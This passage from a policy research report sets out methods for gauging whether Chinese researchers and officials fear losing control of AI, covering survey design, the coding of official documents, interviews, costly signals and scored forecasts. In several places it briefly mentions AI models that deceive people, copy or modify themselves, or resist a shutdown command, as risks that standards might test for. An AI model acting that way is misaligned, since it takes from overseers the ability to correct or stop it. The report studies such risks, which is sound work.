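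The best model for a Chinese survey is one that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Of about 20,000 people invited, 2,778 responded, or 15 percent by AI Impacts' own calculation. A Chinese survey could invite everyone with a mainland address who published in the same conferences and journals in the past two years. Many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, so the team would have to check each person's institution and email address.

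This list would leave out many engineers at companies. The team could add the contributors named in technical reports from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, and report their answers separately. The expanded list would still miss military researchers and anyone whose employer keeps their name off papers.

A low response rate is a problem mainly if the people who respond have different views from those who don't. Suppose 20 percent of 10,000 Chinese researchers are seriously worried about extinction, and 15 percent of the worried researchers answer a survey, but only 10 percent of the rest do. The survey would get 1,100 responses, 300 of them from worried researchers, and would report that 27 percent are worried. The usual margin of error would be under 3 points, even though the estimate would be 7 points too high.

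AI Impacts reduced this risk by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents and sending reminders. It also found that the median estimated chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, both among all respondents and among those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. A Chinese survey should copy these recruitment steps, and someone from the lead university should also contact 300 randomly chosen people who didn't answer and ask them just three questions. If their replies differ greatly from those of the original respondents, the main results need a warning or a correction.

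The vague invitation is harder to defend in China, where an answer about government policy could harm someone's career. The invitation can leave out any mention of extinction, but it should say that some questions are about policy and that people may skip any of them. Payments should come from the Chinese partner, since money from an American foundation might look suspicious to an employer.

Even if a survey promises anonymity, a few personal details could identify someone. "Woman, ten years' experience, safety team at a Hangzhou company" might describe only one person. The survey should therefore ask for no personal details beyond whether someone works at a university, a company or a state institute. It should also keep payment details apart from answers and publish no result for a group of fewer than 20. A personal link prevents people from answering twice but could also connect their names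 to their answers, so the software should delete that connection as soon as they finish. Some researchers will still assume, perhaps correctly, that the authorities can read everything.

### Matching the foreign questions

Chinese results will be easy to misread unless the questions closely match those in foreign surveys. Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. When they asked about machines that could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

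The answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the two. A Chinese survey that used only one form could show a gap of many years between China and the world due entirely to the questionnaire.

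Respondents who had done their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than the others did. They also gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment, according to AI Impacts. Researchers with first degrees in Asia were less likely to respond to the survey, though, and "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea. Many of these people may also now work in California. The finding therefore can't be used to estimate what researchers in China think, but it is a reason to survey them.

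A machine that does every task slightly better than a person would meet the definition Grace and colleagues used without being a superintelligence. The Chinese survey should therefore also ask about AI far more capable than humans, using the same two forms of the question. Its question about control could draw on *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found that experts tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. That survey also asked when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". The Chinese survey needs both questions because someone may think superintelligence can be controlled in principle and still want to wait before building it.

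Some social scientists object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. O'Donovan and colleagues say such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. These are good reasons not to use the dates as forecasts, but a government that wants to know whether Chinese researchers are worried needs their opinions even if they turn out to be wrong.

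The survey can satisfy both sides by opening with O'Donovan and colleagues' question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", before any mention of extinction. The comparison would depend on how coders sort the answers. The often-quoted 3 percent for existential risk doesn't include the 4 percent who named alignment and control, or the 2 percent who named advanced AI. Chinese coders would need the same categories and examples, or they might combine all three groups and report 9 percent for identical answers.

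*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) offers a definition of safety research that avoids the word *anquan*. It covers making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. In that survey, 68 percent of respondents wanted the field to have higher priority. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary software faults, so a similar result in China wouldn't show that respondents fear superintelligence.

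Researchers should also answer the question about the American law. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) put the same policy questions to American voters and AI experts. The two groups broadly agreed on who should manage the risks, but the experts were less supportive of slowing AI down. If Chinese researchers differ from the public in the same way, a foreign government that listens mainly to scientists who warn of catastrophe may overestimate how much those scientists' colleagues support a limit.

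### The bias that remains

| Choice | Reason for it | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Online panel with quotas | Quick and easy to repeat | Misses people who are offline and some minorities |
| Chinese university in the lead | Better wording; legal access | May avoid questions that could offend officials |
| Description of superintelligence | Everyone answers about the same thing | Gives people an idea they didn't have before |
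| "I have not thought about it" | Fewer invented opinions | Cautious people can hide their views |
| Authors at leading conferences | Clear list; comparable with foreign surveys | Misses engineers and military staff who don't publish |
| Payment and a vague invitation | Attracts people without strong views on risk | Busy senior researchers may still decline |
| Broad job categories | Protects respondents | Can't show differences between laboratories |

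### Which studies should come first?

The cheapest study would reuse existing survey answers. O'Donovan and colleagues have answers from about 300 people working in China and could report their results as a group, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. AI Impacts could look for researchers at Chinese institutions in its own data, including the 2024 round described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers are old and the groups are small, but they could show which questions deserve a larger survey.

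| Study | Rank by what it would teach | Rank by feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| New survey of Chinese researchers | 1 | 3 |
| Experiment on the American law, added to an existing poll | 2 | 2 |
| Full public survey with face-to-face interviews | 3 | 4 |
| Separate Chinese results from past researcher surveys | 4 | 1 |

The survey of researchers would be the most informative, because researchers build the systems, some advise ministries, and little is known about their views. If a majority thought a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, foreign governments and foundations would have good reason to pay for more joint work on verification and to look for partners beyond the few scientists who already attend international dialogues. If only one in 20 thought so, governments and foundations should stop presenting those scientists as typical and put more effort into dangers that most Chinese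 researchers do recognise, such as hacking.

The experiment's results would affect how negotiators design and present an agreement more than whether they seek one, since the public has little say in China's strategy. If support rose sharply when the United States accepted the law, that would favour matching national laws, with the American one announced prominently. If support depended on independent checks, negotiators should settle how to verify the limit before announcing it.

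A full public survey would be most useful if it found that most people had never thought about superintelligence. In that case, governments should stop citing Chinese polls as evidence for or against a treaty, and should expect opinion to change quickly once state media begin to discuss the treaty.

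## How can the beliefs of Chinese policymakers be studied?

Nobody can poll China's Politburo in the ordinary way. It has about two dozen members, too few for a sample or for real anonymity, and their answers would probably be official slogans anyway. Party members show loyalty by repeating their leaders' formulas word for word, which is called *biaotai* (表态). Wang (2025) writes in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* that the Party treats anything less than loud repetition as defiance. A minister who privately dismissed the risk of losing control of AI would therefore still tell a pollster that AI must remain under human control.

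Outsiders can classify the content of official documents, interview people close to policy decisions, look for actions that require the government to give something up, and measure the accuracy of forecasts of what it will do next.

### Coding documents by authority

Researchers first have to decide how much weight each document deserves. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes a rule from Alice Miller, who analysed Chinese propaganda for American intelligence and later as an academic. She holds that the authority of a comment depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. Applied to AI, the rankings that Wang and Godwin and Miller's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013) describe give roughly this order:

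| Rank | Kind of source | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Texts that the leadership approves collectively | Third Plenum decision (2024) |
| 2 | Speeches by the Party's general secretary | Xi in Shanghai (2026) |
| 3 | Statements by Politburo members and ministers; *People's Daily* editorials | Chen Yixin's six risks (2026) |
| 4 | Ministry guidelines, spokesmen's remarks, technical standards | TC260's frameworks |
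| 5 | Signed newspaper articles, think-tank reports | CAICT's risk ranking (2025) |

Legal force needs a separate column, because a low-ranking standard can bind companies when a speech by Xi does not.

Without a ranking of sources by authority, it is easy to mistake one person's opinion for Party policy. After the Third Plenum, for example, the *People's Daily* published an article calling for research on "frontier safety technology". Singer and colleagues identify the writer as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so the article ranks well below an editorial.

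Wang argues that repetition within one document doesn't measure importance, and disagrees with analysts who emphasized the 91 uses of *anquan* in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017. Wang recommends following how a fixed phrase spreads between documents and officials. Xi's 2016 phrase "world-class military", for example, very likely came from air force research a few years earlier. If TC260's warning about AI improving itself appeared in a plenum decision, the idea would have moved from rank 4 to rank 1. A long delay wouldn't prove that the leaders had rejected it, since the Party adopted a formula about peace and development in 1978 but did not put it in a Party Congress report until 1987.

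Missing repetition can be a clue too, though an ambiguous one, as when Chen left loss of control off his list.

Once the sources are ranked, two readers separately code each passage, in Chinese, for the risk it names and the action it requires. Wasil and Durgin quote two passages from TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI that show how this works:

| | Passage on dangerous abilities | Passage on users' questions |
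|---|---|---|
| Risk named | Models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves | Illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Who must act | Companies offering the service | Companies offering the service |
| Action required | Pay close attention; treat such models "with caution" | Monitor questions; suspend users after three bad ones in a row or five in a day |
| Strength of action (0–3) | 1 | 3 |

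On this scale, 0 means no action, 1 means attention, 2 means a named measure, and 3 means a measure with a number or penalty. The drafters knew about the dangerous abilities but asked for almost no specific measures against them. This may reflect a lack of experience as much as their priorities, since Chinese censors have years of practice, while tests of whether an AI can copy itself are much newer.

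The readers might disagree about whether the first passage concerns loss of control. A self-copying program could escape its makers, but a criminal could also release one on purpose. The coding rules should therefore have a separate category for abilities that could lead to loss of control.

The readers should also report how far their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose they code 100 passages. Both mark 15 as concerning loss of control, both reject 75, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90 percent. But each marked 20 percent, so they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68 percent, by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

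(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Raw agreement is especially misleading when the subject is rare. If, out of 100 passages, both readers marked the same two, both rejected 90, and each marked four that the other rejected, they would agree on 92 percent, but kappa would be just 0.29. They would mostly be agreeing about passages that obviously had nothing to do with the subject.

Software can extend this work to far more documents. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* uses automated text analysis to sort nearly 5,000 central directives from 1978 to 2017 into three types, one of which sets red lines for local officials. Human readers would still have to check a sample of the results.

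Military crises provide some evidence that it is useful to weigh Chinese statements by the speaker's rank. Godwin and Miller trace the statements China made before it attacked Vietnam in February 1979. Regional officials protested in July 1978, a vice foreign minister took up the matter in August, and the Foreign Ministry began protesting in its own name in October. On 25 December, a *People's Daily* editorial declared that Vietnam had "gone far enough". The language became blunter as the speakers' rank rose. But China also issued escalating warnings over Taiwan at least four times between 1991 and 2004 without attacking the island, so even high-level statements don't reliably predict action.

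The main weakness of coding is that researchers see only what the Party decides to publish. Wang distinguishes an internal system (*neibu*, 内部), where officials argue, from an open one (*gongkai*, 公开), where they announce what they have decided. The announced formula is often an instruction to combine two competing goals, such as development and security, so coders have to guess which goal officials would favor if they had to choose.

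### Interviewing people close to the decisions

Advisers, drafters of standards, former officials and participants in expert dialogues can describe some of the arguments that published texts leave out. Interviewers should list possible interviewees by role and include some who think the danger of AI is exaggerated. They should ask about events, such as who wanted a clause and what a ministry cut from a draft, rather than about what Xi thinks, which most advisers can only guess. They should also record whether each claim is first-hand, and check it against documents and with someone from a different institution.

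Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents for their history of CnAISDA, but still couldn't establish which ministry had backed it. Former officials sometimes reveal more. Two members of a political reform group that the Party set up in 1986 later described how it spent two days choosing a phrase to sum up its decision. The accounts that Wang cites date from 1997 or later. If an inside account of how officials drafted Xi's Shanghai speech takes as long, the first would appear in the late 2030s.

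Research in China is getting harder. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) describes journalists struggling to get visas, and police investigating and even detaining private analysts. Patience and a Chinese colleague with good contacts help, but one foreign researcher who went to China for a year needed six months to arrange the first interview.

Researchers disagree about how far the need for access distorts their work. Some say that everyone who works on China censors themselves, often by choosing a harmless topic. Others reply that academic journals publish plenty of harsh findings and that exposing a scandal would help a researcher's career. Foreign editors may also press for a more critical tone than the evidence supports. A team can guard against both pressures by writing down its questions and coding rules before the first interview, and by having someone who doesn't need a visa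 check the conclusions.

The people interviewed face greater risks than the researchers do. In *Ethics in Social Science Research on China*, Alpermann recalls that village leaders took him and a colleague to households for interviews, and asks how free the villagers were to refuse. He later used the material for a thesis, a book and an article on village self-administration. The villagers could not have agreed to these uses because he hadn't planned them yet. Similar doubts about consent would arise if the director of a Chinese AI laboratory picked the engineers for a foreign visitor to interview.

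Interviewers should ask for consent when no superior is present, and ask again before using the material for a new purpose. Spoken consent may be safer than a signed form, which can frighten people and leaves a record of their names. Interviewers should never ask for internal Party documents. They also need legal advice before taking notes out of the country. *Researching China in Hard Times* warns that security rules could bring heavy penalties for merely collecting or transmitting data, and that researchers no longer know what is allowed. Interviewing former officials abroad is safer, though their relatives may still live in China. Researchers should leave out any fact that could have come from only one person, even if it is their best finding.

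The main weakness of interviews is that the people who agree to them are unrepresentative. They often have foreign contacts to maintain, and advisers may exaggerate their influence on ministers.

### Looking for costly behaviour

One way to study what Chinese policymakers believe about AI risk is to look at government spending on safety, because a government that fears losing control of AI should be willing to give something up to prevent it. However, Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *China x AI Reference list* that they know of no systematic analysis of Chinese spending on AI safety. They found one call for proposals from 2023, in which a state science foundation offered 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for each of six projects. Only two of the six research directions clearly concerned safety.

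The six grants total 3 million yuan, while estimates put the state's main AI project, which runs until 2030, at around 50 billion. This gap is weak evidence that the state neglects safety. The government publishes no spending figures for the larger project, which also funds some work on assessing safety risks, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that laboratories spend more on safety than the foundation does.

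Binding rules are good evidence of what policymakers believe only if the rules require a sacrifice, such as slower AI development. Whether China's existing AI rules slow its developers is disputed, and some scholars think regulators are helping companies.

Almost any action can look like proof of concern afterwards, so researchers should decide beforehand what would count. This is one possible list, with the end of 2028 as the deadline:

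| Behaviour | Evidence of real concern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A public, growing fund for research on keeping AI under control | No such fund, while other AI spending grows |
| Staffing | State testers with legal power to examine unreleased models | CnAISDA has no staff, and no other body has the power |
| Binding rules | The planned standard on agents requires a shutdown test and bars models that fail | The final standard covers only careless errors and data leaks |
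| Enforcement | A regulator punishes a company solely for failing a control test | Regulators punish political content and ignore failed control tests |
| Delays | Officials hold back a leading Chinese model because it resisted shutdown | Officials let such a model launch on schedule |

The strongest evidence would be officials delaying a leading domestic model, because they would be sacrificing progress they badly want. A delay to protect trade secrets would not count. Z.ai's two-week delay in August 2026 does not count either, because the company announced it itself and it concerned hacking.

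The main weakness of this method is that an action, or a failure to act, can have several motives. Officials who fear runaway AI might still let a risky model launch because they are more afraid of falling behind the United States. They could also stop a launch with a private phone call, so a lack of public enforcement is weaker evidence than a clear case of it.

### Scoring dated forecasts

China specialists often explain policies after the fact, which makes it hard to tell whether they could have predicted them. By making forecasts, they commit to a view before the outcome is known. Singer and colleagues came close to this in June 2025 when they named the next month's Shanghai conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They would watch how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang then proposed a world AI organisation.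 An optimist could call this a pass, but a sceptic could call it a failure because it placed no duty on any Chinese developer. Nobody can score the prediction because it didn't include a probability and a precise outcome.

A better question would be, "By 31 December 2027, will China publish a mandatory national standard that requires companies to test whether an AI agent obeys a command to stop?" Perhaps 20 specialists would each give a probability, and a referee would check the official standards database on that date. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the standard appears, a specialist who said 70 percent scores 0.09 and one who said 20 percent scores 0.64.

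The result on one question depends mostly on luck, so the specialists would need to answer dozens. They should also have to beat the simple rule of always answering "5 percent." If only two of 40 proposed policies happen, someone following that rule gets an excellent average score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about China.

The main weakness is that a correct forecast of a policy doesn't reveal the belief behind the policy. A specialist might predict the standard correctly just by knowing the drafting committee's timetable. To connect forecasts with beliefs, the organisers could first ask each specialist how likely it is that China's leaders seriously fear losing control of AI. If the specialists who think the fear is real forecast costly safety measures better than those who don't, that would be some evidence for their view of the leadership.

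### What agreement between methods would show

Agreement between methods raises confidence only if the methods could have disagreed. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that Chinese leaders do or don't seriously fear loss of control. In this invented example, the coded documents are 1.5 times as likely if the fear is real as if it isn't, the interviews twice as likely, and an officially imposed delay three times as likely. If the three are independent, the odds that the fear is real become 1.5 × 2 × 3, or 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. But if the documents and the advisers are both just repeating Xi's speech, they may add nothing, and the delay alone gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

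Disagreement among these kinds of evidence would also be informative. If documents warned strongly about AI risk and advisers were worried, but the government made no sacrifices to reduce the risk, that would suggest that the leaders don't share the experts' fear, or that they share it but care more about growth.

Even complete agreement might not reveal what Xi privately believes. Batke and Melton (2017), in the online magazine ChinaFile, consider his early promises of economic reform, which he followed with policies that favoured the state. He may have been sincere but too weak to deliver, voicing a consensus he didn't share, or contradictory in his own views. Outsiders couldn't tell which, even with his words and several years of his actions to study. A negotiator may not need to know a leader's private beliefs at first, since a leader who fears losing control of AI and one who merely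 finds a limit useful could sign the same agreement, but their reasons would matter once the agreement became hard to keep.

### Applying the same standard to American officials

American leaders' beliefs also have to be inferred from words and actions that don't always match. Singer and colleagues report that President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The next month in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Coded by the speaker's rank, these statements suggest little concern. Spending also suggests little concern. The United States had promised $11 million to an international network of safety institutes, but $3.8 million of it was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the administration largely dismantled. However, in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute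 and kept many of its core functions, which a government with no interest in the risks could have abolished.

A Chinese analyst who read only the speeches would have missed this, and an American who takes Washington's warnings about AI as sincere and Beijing's as propaganda makes a similar mistake. American officials also repeat their president's phrases, and Godwin and Miller point out that Washington has its own hierarchy of warnings, from a spokesman's statement up to the president's. Public budgets, congressional hearings and memoirs make American policy easier to study, but they can't establish what Trump privately believes about superintelligence either.
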